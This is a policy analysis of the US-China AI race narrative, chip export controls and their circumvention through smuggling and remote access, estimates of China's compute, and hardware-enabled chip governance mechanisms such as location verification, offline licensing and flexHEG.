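Companies and politicians have told a simpler story, in which America must beat China. *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces the history of that story. One of the four summarises it in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws its evidence from newspaper advertisements, testimony to Congress, company submissions to the government, political donations and officials' careers.

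According to Transformer, Americans began to fear losing an AI race in 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Others went on to use the race for many purposes:

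| Speaker | Claim about the race | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook (2018) | Restrictions would make America fall behind Chinese competitors | Freedom to develop technology such as facial recognition |
| Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | China was spending three times as much as America on AI | A larger Pentagon budget for AI |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | China could overtake America economically and militarily | Tighter controls on chip exports |
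| NVIDIA | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser controls on chip exports |
| David Sacks, White House adviser | America wins if the world runs on American technology | Chinese AI that runs on American chips |
| OpenAI (2025) | American AI must prevail over Chinese AI | Faster data-centre construction and fewer copyright limits on training data |

Amodei cited the AI race as a reason to withhold chips from China, while NVIDIA and Sacks cited it as a reason to sell them there. Several of the other demands had little to do with controlling chips, so companies could have made them even if nobody had studied compute governance.

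Abiri found the same pattern in company submissions to the Trump administration in 2025. OpenAI argued that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* describes how industry and national-security groups have also cited the race to resist competition and privacy rules.

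Researchers had a larger role in Transformer's account. It reports that, after ChatGPT came out, senior members of the Biden administration worried that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. Restricting chips to slow China down followed naturally from these worries. Transformer names CSET and RAND, another research organisation, among the groups that appear to have shaped the administration's thinking, along with technology leaders and investors such as Eric Schmidt, who chaired a national commission on AI. Open Philanthropy funded both CSET and RAND, and is Transformer's main funder.

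In the clearest example, a 2024 essay, Amodei described an "entente strategy" in which allied countries would scale up AI quickly and keep important chips from their rivals. He credited the idea to a RAND draft, so a think tank's proposal about chips became part of a company leader's public case for getting ahead. This is only one example, and it doesn't show that Amodei or his readers were less hostile towards China beforehand.

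### Whether talk of a race brings one about

Researchers saw early on that talk of an AI race could help cause one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the risks of describing AI development as a race, as well as those of an actual race, including less care over safety and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for other descriptions that would encourage cooperation.

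In a commentary a year later, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019) similarly warned that the main danger for each country was that the perception of a race would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems. By 2024 CNAS was calling for compute governance, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, so people who want to control chips can also be wary of talk of a race.

Talk of an AI race could be self-fulfilling. If American leaders say that China is racing and act accordingly, Chinese leaders may decide that holding back is too risky, which would then appear to prove the Americans right. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, fear that the United States could provoke China in this way. They see three dangers for the United States: it could lose the race, the race could lead to war, or people could lose control of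 AI altogether.

Rendall and his co-authors think that only Washington is promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In September 2026, the New York Times quoted President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and his co-authors see no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, but they think it might feel compelled to try if the American idea of a race takes hold. In the race model, that would be a rise in the follower's enmity, which forces the leader to be less safe.

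Chinese policy documents support their reading of Beijing's aims. Transformer notes that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI. China's March 2026 five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt to build AGI would probably require.

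Abiri is less reassuring. In 2018, Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the "high ground" in critical AI technologies. In 2023, China dropped a proposal to license all generative AI services in advance, though it kept its content rules and security assessments. Some scholars attribute the decision to drop it to competition with the United States. Both accounts can be true, because China can compete hard over chips and commercial AI without aiming for superintelligence. Competition of that kind can still weaken safety rules.

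There is little direct evidence that American talk has changed Chinese behaviour. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer about a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, held just as the White House released its AI Action Plan. The plan's opening line says the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

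The argument predicts this kind of harm, but this is a single anecdote. If race talk strongly affected Beijing, Chinese plans should have shifted clearly towards AGI after years of it, but so far they have shifted only slightly. That could be changing, since Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. The export controls also probably affect Chinese leaders' view of American intentions more than anything a researcher writes.

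Another reply is that the rivalry came first. China's plan and Altman's warning both date from 2017, three years before Buchanan's paper. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves wrote that the rhetoric reflected real changes, as companies competed for a small pool of researchers and countries announced ambitions to lead. Compute research is therefore unlikely to have started the race, but it could still have made the rivalry worse by persuading both sides that chips would decide the outcome.

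But American officials don't consistently act as if they believe that. Rendall and colleagues take the H200 sales and other relaxations of the chip controls as a sign that the United States hasn't fully committed to racing, though David Sacks would say that selling chips is how America wins.

Talk of an AI race has had a more visible effect on safety rules inside the United States. When President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, the White House said its "onerous" requirements threatened American technological leadership. This argument helped undo the order's requirement to report very large training runs, one of the few measures from the compute governance literature that the United States had adopted.

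### Whether safety rules need security language

Researchers can defend using the language of national security on practical grounds, because officials may not listen to anything else. Samm Sacks told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If so, a researcher who avoided the subject might have no influence on safety.

This argument has some merit. Biden's order rested partly on fears about weapons, and Abiri reports that in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic warned about competition from China but also asked the government to develop ways of assessing powerful AI systems quickly. Such assessments could reveal dangers unrelated to China.

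But Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, and opponents of regulation can also use national-security language. In 2024, California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

The effect of security language depends on whether it is about a shared danger or about a rival. Neither country wants to lose control of an AI system or see terrorists use AI to make a pathogen. In the race model, fear of such disasters lowers enmity, because it makes a rival's safe win look better by comparison. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state would benefit if a rival lost control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about safety. They cite a Cold War precedent in which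 the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

Fear of the rival has the opposite effect. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who thought this way about AI might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of it rather than fall behind. Their enmity would be close to 1 or even higher, and Armstrong and colleagues do not analyze values above 1.

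Researchers can therefore reduce the risk by justifying chip controls as protection against accidents and terrorism, which Chinese officials also have reason to fear, rather than as a source of American advantage. But they can't make policymakers keep to that justification.

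## What withholding chips does to the rival's effort

A country that can't buy chips may get less AI work done because it has less compute than it otherwise would. It may also try harder, by building its own chip factories, smuggling chips, or learning to do more with less compute.

Withholding chips can make a race less dangerous by slowing the follower. In the race model, a longer lead lets the leader take more precautions. But the follower's extra effort in response can cancel that benefit. The lead shrinks if the follower's new chip factories succeed, and if the chip ban has also made the follower's decision-makers more afraid of losing, they will accept more danger to get ahead.

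A chip ban can hurt a buyer within months, but building a chip industry takes many years, so withholding chips could slow a rival for a while and then leave it resentful and with its own supply. Which effect matters more depends on when the most powerful AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks America's lead in chips will be decisive if AI progress accelerates sharply in the next few years, but agrees that China will be in a strong position if that doesn't happen until the 2030s.

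The rival can react with hostility before either effect occurs. BIS issued its rule on overseas data centres on 16 November 2026, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, before the rule had taken effect, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*.

### How much compute China has

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, projected in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. CSIS used shipment data from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Its Chinese total consisted of about 2.7 million foreign chips modified for the Chinese market and 1.9 million chips from Huawei, which designs China's best-known AI chips.

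CSIS left out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it missed much of what China could use. But it may have overcounted legal imports, because its projection included the H20, which Washington blocked for part of 2025. It also counted weak and strong chips equally, which makes the gap look smaller than it is.

Later estimates use H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and remote access, and put China's supply at about 2.8 million. A second analyst then also arrived at 2.8 million by estimating how much compute China's chatbots, businesses, surveillance systems and training runs need. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because ChinaTalk's second figure assumes that only 20% of China's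 chips are working at any moment, and changing that by one percentage point moves the total by roughly 186,000.

By October 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, put the total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. CSIS's figure is also 4.6 million, but this is a coincidence, since CSIS counted chips of every strength. IFP also estimated that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China.

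The controls probably don't explain that whole gap. A Chinese research team expects China to spend about $220 billion on AI in 2026 and the United States $840 billion, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026). A country that spends about a quarter as much would have fewer chips even if it could buy them freely.

But Chinese companies might spend far more if they could buy NVIDIA's best chips. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in President Biden's White House, is certain they would. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, he says that without the controls China would have used state subsidies to build some of the largest data centres in the world. He is defending a policy he worked on, but he can also point to Chinese AI companies that say they are short of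 compute.

### How much compute gets round the controls

Nearly half of China's AI compute has come through gaps in the controls. IFP estimated that remote access to overseas data centres supplied 24% of it and smuggled chips another 22%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that remote access supplied about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, but a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. The training share is higher because the rented chips sit in large clusters. Seven months earlier, ChinaTalk had put remote access at more than a third of all Chinese compute. It changed the figure after rebuilding its model, so all these shares are rough.

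The most detailed estimate of smuggling comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It concludes that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI approached the total from both ends of the trade:

- At the export end, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling.
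- At the Chinese end, it multiplied the estimated number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each one sells, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

The detection rate is the weakest part of Epoch AI's estimate, because Epoch AI based it partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The central estimate is about a third of China's compute. That share is larger than IFP's, partly because Epoch AI left rented chips out of the total.

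In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Because of these leaks, the controls have held China back less than their text implies. Washington can therefore still take a lot of compute away from China by enforcing the controls better.

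### What the November 2026 rule has done so far

Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, missed its November 2026 date for releasing its flagship model GLM-5.5, mostly for reasons other than the new rule. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, the model was already late before the rule, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation (training a model on a more capable one's answers). Zhipu then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but a person familiar with the matter said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

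Another developer, Moonshot, rents much of its compute abroad and usually releases a major model every six months. According to a source, it expects that a release would take a year or more if it lost all overseas access. It has been looking for chips to rent in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. These forecasts come from unnamed people, and companies that want the rule relaxed have a reason to exaggerate the damage.

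Larger companies have more protection. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to hold big stockpiles of NVIDIA chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, though Tencent's president has said its model training will slow. A Chinese analyst in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) thinks existing H20 and H200 chips could keep companies' current services running for six to twelve months, but expects trouble when they need to train their next flagship models.

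ChinaTalk estimated how many months later Chinese companies would reach a given amount of compute because of the rule. The delay by the end of 2028 grows by a little over a month for every ten percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule actually stops. The six months in the article's title would therefore require the rule to stop more than half of that rented compute. How much it stops depends on enforcement and on how officials interpret an exemption for systems that recommend videos or products. The estimate covers compute rather than capability, and ChinaTalk expects the gap between models to be narrower.

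### Huawei's output and the gap between models

China can't yet replace the missing chips itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as NVIDIA in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. In a publication from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, David Feith reports that NVIDIA's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027.

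Memory is a large part of the problem. AI chips need stacks of very fast memory, and the Chinese company CXMT has only recently begun making a type that South Korean firms have shipped since 2022. According to Hindustan Times, only a fifth of what CXMT makes is usable.

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than one would expect from these numbers. IFP puts them about 6.5 months behind, and Hindustan Times says around six. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports IFP's calculation that a sixteenfold advantage in training compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation erases roughly half of that lead. The effect of distillation is hard to verify because outsiders can't see how much a Chinese developer learned from American models.

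If the split is roughly right, a developer that learns by copying the leader's answers can stay close behind but can't easily use the same method to get ahead. A six-month gap that depends on copying may therefore be safer than one that doesn't.

CSIS argues that national chip totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for a single laboratory to keep up. In its view, China could already match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, and might keep pace as they grew several times larger. But China would struggle once a single model needed millions of chips, which CSIS expects by 2030 if current trends continue.

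### Whether the controls made China try harder

China clearly works hard at making its own chips. It is much less clear how much of that work it would have done anyway.

Beijing launched both its main chip investment fund and its Made in China 2025 industrial strategy years before the export controls, as Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, points out. Anthropic favours tighter controls, so it has a reason to stress this, but the dates are not in dispute. McGuire describes how the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020 because of worries about its 5G equipment. Huawei would therefore have wanted a Chinese supply chain even if the United States had never restricted AI chip sales to China as a whole.

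Government plans have continued in the same direction. China's current five-year plan stresses homegrown innovation and resilience, according to Pak in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*. Made in China 2025 already had similar aims, so the plan is weak evidence of a new effort. In 2023, a few months after the first controls, the Communist Party created a powerful commission for science and technology. The timing fits a response to the controls, but CSIS attributes the reorganisation partly to Beijing having earlier given its science ministry more work than it could manage.

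The controls probably did more to change what Chinese companies buy, though NVIDIA still made 34% of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to market research cited in The Standard's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects* (2026). An economist at Hong Kong University therefore overstated the change when telling Pak that Chinese chipmakers "have the whole Chinese market". Reuters also found more than $3 billion of Chinese projects designed around restricted NVIDIA chips. Many Chinese companies still prefer American chips when they can get them, and they might have bought few Chinese ones without the controls.

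Beijing has pushed Chinese companies further toward domestic chips than Washington did. After the United States allowed H20 sales to resume in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. Hindustan Times reports that it then effectively blocked the H200 to make companies use Chinese alternatives, though Global Times reports that NVIDIA shipped $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in a single quarter. A government that only wanted more compute would have welcomed these chips. Beijing may have learned from the controls not to depend on American supply, or it may always have meant to protect its own chipmakers once they were good enough. Only in the first case would its restrictions be a side effect of the controls.

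The clearest new effort is in espionage. Buckley and Barnes report in *China's spies set sights on AI chips years before Nvidia scandal* that China's Ministry of State Security added overcoming Western technology barriers to its priorities in 2026. Officials told Buckley and Barnes that the ministry had set up a team to help Chinese firms acquire or smuggle chips. Nobody would need to smuggle chips that were on open sale, so the controls caused at least the smuggling part of this effort. But a smuggled chip replaces one that a company would otherwise have bought, so smuggling only restores capacity that China lost to the controls.

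Some analysts expect the latest restrictions to speed up China's progress towards self-sufficiency. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has thanked President Trump and said that overtaking the United States is only a matter of time, though he has a commercial interest in customers believing this. Huawei has brought forward the release of its next training chip by nine months, to early 2027. It announced the change before the November rule, so that rule did not prompt it, though earlier ones may have contributed.

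Extra effort can even slow China down at first. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) argues that a shortage of compute forces Chinese companies to choose between better models now and less exposure to sanctions later. Engineers who spend months making a model run on Huawei chips have less time to build a better one. Analysts interviewed by Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* expect the gap with the US to widen in the near term and China to become less vulnerable over time. One of them, Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls, calls 2027 "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

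None of this amounts to racing unless developers also give up safety, and there is little evidence on whether they do. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, but doesn't show that chip shortages were the reason. Shortages could still make the problem worse. Hindustan Times notes that the smaller laboratories are unprofitable and must keep releasing models to raise money. A company short of both compute and cash might well cut back on testing first.

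### What DeepSeek shows

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, reportedly at very low cost. Critics of the chip controls cite the model as proof that the controls don't work, or that they backfire by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

McGuire says DeepSeek's model didn't surprise him. At that stage a developer could still build a good model with relatively few chips, and he thinks DeepSeek used more than it claimed and may have spent around $500 million. He thinks the controls were always going to hurt more as training runs grew. He recalls that in 2021 and 2022 the administration worked on the theory that more compute would keep producing better AI, though some officials, including him, thought this likely rather than certain. That helps explain why the rule came so early, but it doesn't show that compute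 governance research persuaded anyone, because officials could have taken the theory straight from AI companies.

Chip scarcity was probably one of several pressures that pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, cites both the export restrictions and tighter access to finance. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Congress much the same in April 2026 and added that Beijing prioritises putting AI to use over reaching AGI. Even without the controls, Chinese companies would have had less money than American ones and would have wanted cheaper models.

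Anthropic argues that efficiency can't make up for a lack of chips, because finding better algorithms takes many experiments, which need compute, and a developer with more chips gains more from each improvement. This seems right for methods that both sides know. The argument would fail if a Chinese laboratory found a much better method and kept it secret, and Anthropic notes that Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models private.

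DeepSeek is also an imperfect test of what a developer can do without American chips. Anthropic cites government and media reports that the company trained its latest model on chips the United States bans from sale to China. If so, its success is partly due to smuggling. A fairer test would be a leading model trained entirely on Chinese chips.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

People who want slower AI development often support the controls because they expect a larger lead to make a slowdown possible. American developers with a two-year lead over Chinese ones can spend a year on safety and still be ahead, whereas with a three-month lead, even a short delay could put them behind.

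Anthropic argued in a May 2026 paper that tighter chip controls and less distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for advanced AI. In a close race, it argued, companies would feel pressure to skip safety measures and governments would hesitate to require them. Anthropic also expects a large lead to make talks with China on safety more productive.

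In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explicitly linked slowing down to the lead over authoritarian countries. He wrote that "pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead" and that democracies should therefore keep it as large as possible.

One difficulty is that slowing down uses up the lead. In the better of the Anthropic paper's two scenarios for 2028, America's lead is still growing and American labs are still releasing much more capable models. The company recommends stricter controls, action against distillation and more exports of American AI, but it doesn't say when American developers should start using their lead to work on safety. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares Anthropic's confidence in such claims to religious faith.

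In the race model, the lead that matters is the one over the nearest rival, which for a leading American laboratory is usually another American laboratory. Withholding chips from China doesn't widen that lead. Even in Anthropic's better scenario, several American companies are at the frontier. They would still need an agreement or a law to slow down together, though a lead over China could make either easier to get.

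The best example of a company using a lead for safety comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 it gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Holding the model back would have achieved much less if a Chinese competitor had already been offering a similar one to everyone. So a lead of even a few months can give defenders time to fix flaws. But Anthropic delayed the wider release of a finished model, which is easier than delaying the next one. It also cited Mythos Preview as a reason to act faster to extend America's lead.

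The American government's record is less encouraging. The United States has been well ahead in compute since the controls began, yet it dropped the reporting requirement for very large training runs and gave up part of its hardware advantage by approving H200 sales. In the role-playing games described earlier, leading teams didn't slow down for safety either.

Part of the reason may be that nobody has decided how large a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian writes that several people in Washington told her stricter controls would make the United States more comfortable slowing down. She asked how far ahead the country would need to be, and no one had a clear answer. Chinese models had trailed American ones in evaluations throughout the previous year, yet people kept describing China as catching up.

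Qian, a researcher at GovAI, thinks the obstacle is more psychological than technical. Officials who fear losing look beyond the benchmarks to China's energy supply, its factories or a secret breakthrough, and they often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. A longer lead doesn't remove these fears. McGuire's argument partly supports her view. He wants a lead of 18 to 24 months because China might put AI to use faster, so he already has another purpose for the extra time.

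The argument that a lead makes AI development safer would be stronger if its supporters said in advance how many months of lead they wanted and how they would use them. A government could, for example, commit to longer safety testing whenever independent evaluators found that the nearest foreign model was at least a year behind. Without such a commitment, officials can always put off slowing down until the next set of controls is in place.

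## Chip-level controls and the other uses states can make of them

American officials could find smuggled chips more easily if every chip had a function that verified its location. Researchers have designed several functions of this kind, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, which report on or limit how someone uses a chip. They can be in the chip itself, its server or its firmware (the basic software that controls the chip). Some are already available, while others are only designs.

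A government might later use a chip-level control for a purpose its designers did not intend. The mildest controls only report information. Stricter ones prevent a chip from running without permission, and the strictest would let someone shut it down remotely. To turn a reporting control into a remote shutdown, a government would have to change the firmware, the law, or who holds the cryptographic keys. Some designs would need much more change than others.

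O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that technical researchers can't foresee every policy use of these mechanisms or judge whether each one will be desirable. Their paper drew on a 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They think research should give governments tools that they can use or leave alone, because new hardware takes years to reach the market and work that starts in a crisis would come too late. The drawback of preparing early is that later governments will inherit the tools.

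### Location verification

Location verification relies on the time a signal takes to travel. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one popular method, in which a "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip. The chip signs its reply with its own secret key, which proves that the reply came from that chip. The server times the round trip, and the operator uses that time to calculate the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

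A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server 10 milliseconds after the server contacted it, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the owner claims that the chip is in Malaysia. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds, and a 10-millisecond reply would rule it out. The same reply time to a server in Hanoi would not rule out China, because the border is less than 200 kilometres away. An inspector using the Hanoi server would need a faster reply, or replies to several servers for which the possible locations overlap only outside China.

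Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay, so the chip is usually closer than the calculation suggests, and a slow network can make a legal chip seem too far away. A failed check is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof of smuggling.

The method works on existing hardware, because modern GPUs can already sign a reply, and developers have demonstrated it on H100 chips. It may also be cheap. Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that CSET compared such signals with site inspections and sworn statements from companies, and concluded in September 2026 that the signals were the least expensive way to check where chips are.

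A chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, so a government that wants to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad has a reason to ask for more than location data.

### Attestation of chips and workloads

NVIDIA's existing attestation service checks only the chip and its firmware. Workload attestation would also prove what the chip had computed. A protected part of the chip would record facts about a job, such as the number of operations, and sign the record. An auditor would check the signature and compare the record with the developer's declaration.

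O'Gara and colleagues think such records could cover the amount of compute, the data and the training methods a developer used. They also think auditors might be able to test a model without seeing its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. This would protect trade secrets but remains a proposal. Ansari lists cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms.

A cruder method already works when nobody is trying to evade it. Software classifiers can guess what a cluster is doing from its power use, network traffic, and processor and memory activity. Ansari reports that such classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested them against an owner who disguises the work, and they are less accurate when a developer splits a training run between cloud companies.

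### Licences, off-switches and throttling

Offline licensing would make a chip's operation depend on a permit that the chip can check without a constant internet connection. Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie. The system would work roughly like this:

1. The chip generates a random number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old licence.
2. The owner sends the number to the licensing authority.
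3. The authority uses its private key to sign a licence for a set amount of computation.
4. The chip checks the signature against a public key in its permanent memory.
5. The chip deducts each computation from the allowance and stops when nothing is left.

Petrie would build the check into thousands of small security blocks, each of which could disable essential parts of the chip on its own. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so the whole system would take up little of the chip. An owner would have to defeat many blocks to bypass the check, but every block would be exposed on the chip's surface.

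If a chip needs a renewable licence to run, the licensing authority can shut it down remotely without sending a command, by refusing the next licence. The length of the licence matters about as much as the hardware, because it determines how soon a refusal takes effect. With a year-long licence, the owner may have months to challenge the refusal or find other chips, while a one-day licence lets the authority stop a data centre almost at once.

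Throttling slows a chip without stopping it. Encrypting the connections between chips could enforce the limit on cluster size mentioned earlier by allowing full speed only inside an approved group. O'Gara and colleagues note that the encryption would also make models harder to steal, which gives owners a reason to want it.

Companies have used throttling for their own purposes. In 2021 NVIDIA sold gaming cards with software that detected Ethereum cryptocurrency mining and roughly halved its speed, because the company wanted the cards to go to gamers. Users later bypassed the limit. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip designers could also use monitoring to enforce their terms of service, for instance against customers who put cheap gaming cards in data centres. Manufacturers may therefore use these functions for other purposes before any government does.

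### How flexHEG would combine these functions

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is a design by Petrie and colleagues that could do several of these jobs at once. A "guarantee processor" would sit beside the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. All instructions and data going to or from the AI chip would pass through this second processor, which could count operations, check a licence, limit connections to other chips, or sign a report for an inspector.

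The design is flexible because its rules would be in firmware, which the responsible parties could update as the risks changed. A single enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks. But if someone broke into it, or gained control of the updates, no other part of the design would stop them.

FlexHEG would take years to build. In April 2026, Ansari cited an earlier assessment that no on-chip mechanism had a working prototype, and rated on-chip metering, including flexHEG, as still needing research. Once built, though, flexHEG would be very easy to repurpose. One signed update could make a guarantee processor that had only written reports start blocking unlicensed jobs.

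### What a government would have to change

| Mechanism | Status in late 2026 | Change needed to refuse unapproved use | Change needed to disable chips remotely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Works on existing chips | Firmware that stops the chip after a failed check, and a rule requiring owners to install it | Firmware that obeys a stop order, and someone with the key to send one |
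| Chip attestation | Available on newer NVIDIA chips | Firmware or cloud software that acts on a failed check | The same as for location verification |
| Workload attestation | Classifiers tested with cooperative users; signed proofs only proposed | Firmware that compares each job with a list of permitted ones | A list that permits nothing |
| Offline licensing | Proposed | None, since this is its purpose | None; the key holder stops renewing licences |
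| Throttled connections | Proposed for AI clusters | None for large clusters | A speed limit close to zero |
| FlexHEG | Proposed | A signed firmware update | A signed firmware update |

The big step for the mechanisms that already work is to block prohibited uses of a chip instead of only reporting them. An owner can delete a monitoring program from a server, so such a program can't enforce much. To enforce a rule, a government would have to put it in firmware that the owner can't replace.

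Chip makers already use digital signatures to stop their chips from running altered firmware, and they hold the signing keys. O'Gara and colleagues note that some mechanisms may need only software or firmware updates. In principle, a government with power over a chip maker could order it to add a restriction to chips already in use. Owners might refuse the update, but they would eventually need new software from the same company.

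Skilled owners can tamper with any of these mechanisms, and governments have the most skill and money to do it. Ansari therefore thinks designers should aim to make tampering visible, as nuclear inspectors do with seals, rather than impossible. These differences in skill and money also affect who would suffer most if a state repurposed the controls. China might be able to disable an off-switch in some of its chips, but a small country or a start-up probably couldn't.

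Researchers have already proposed some of the uses that critics call repurposing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that officials could trace chips to countries under export controls and deactivate them there. They think this could keep trade open, because Washington would have less reason to restrict sales to third countries if it could disable diverted chips individually. Buyers in those countries might welcome the trade but still dislike needing Washington's permission to use their own equipment.

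### Beijing's questions about the H20

Beijing objected to such functions before any law required them. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain suspected backdoors (hidden ways to access or control a device) in the H20. The regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either function.

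NVIDIA denied that it did. Days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that NVIDIA's chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and should not have any. He compared mandatory kill switches to the Clipper chip, a failed 1993 American scheme to give the government access to encrypted calls. He rejected a comparison with the functions that find or erase a lost phone, because those are optional and under the user's control.

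Talk about chip-level controls therefore did diplomatic harm, even though nobody had shown that the H20 contained any. The regulator took claims by American experts and lawmakers as a reason to distrust an American product. Compute governance researchers may have contributed, since they were among those publicly discussing such controls, but the regulator didn't say which experts it meant.

But Beijing had other reasons to turn against the H20. It wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and had distrusted American network equipment for more than a decade. The questions came about two weeks after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, when a security scare would have been a convenient way to discourage buyers. Chinese companies kept buying NVIDIA's chips, so they don't seem to have expected a sudden shutdown. The research may have given Beijing a better argument for a policy it already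 preferred.

### The Chip Security Act

The lawmakers' proposal that Beijing complained about was the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 8 May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version a week later. A House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. It is now one of three chip bills planned for the annual defence bill, which Congress had not passed as of 4 December. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had discussed the three bills with lawmakers but not endorsed them.

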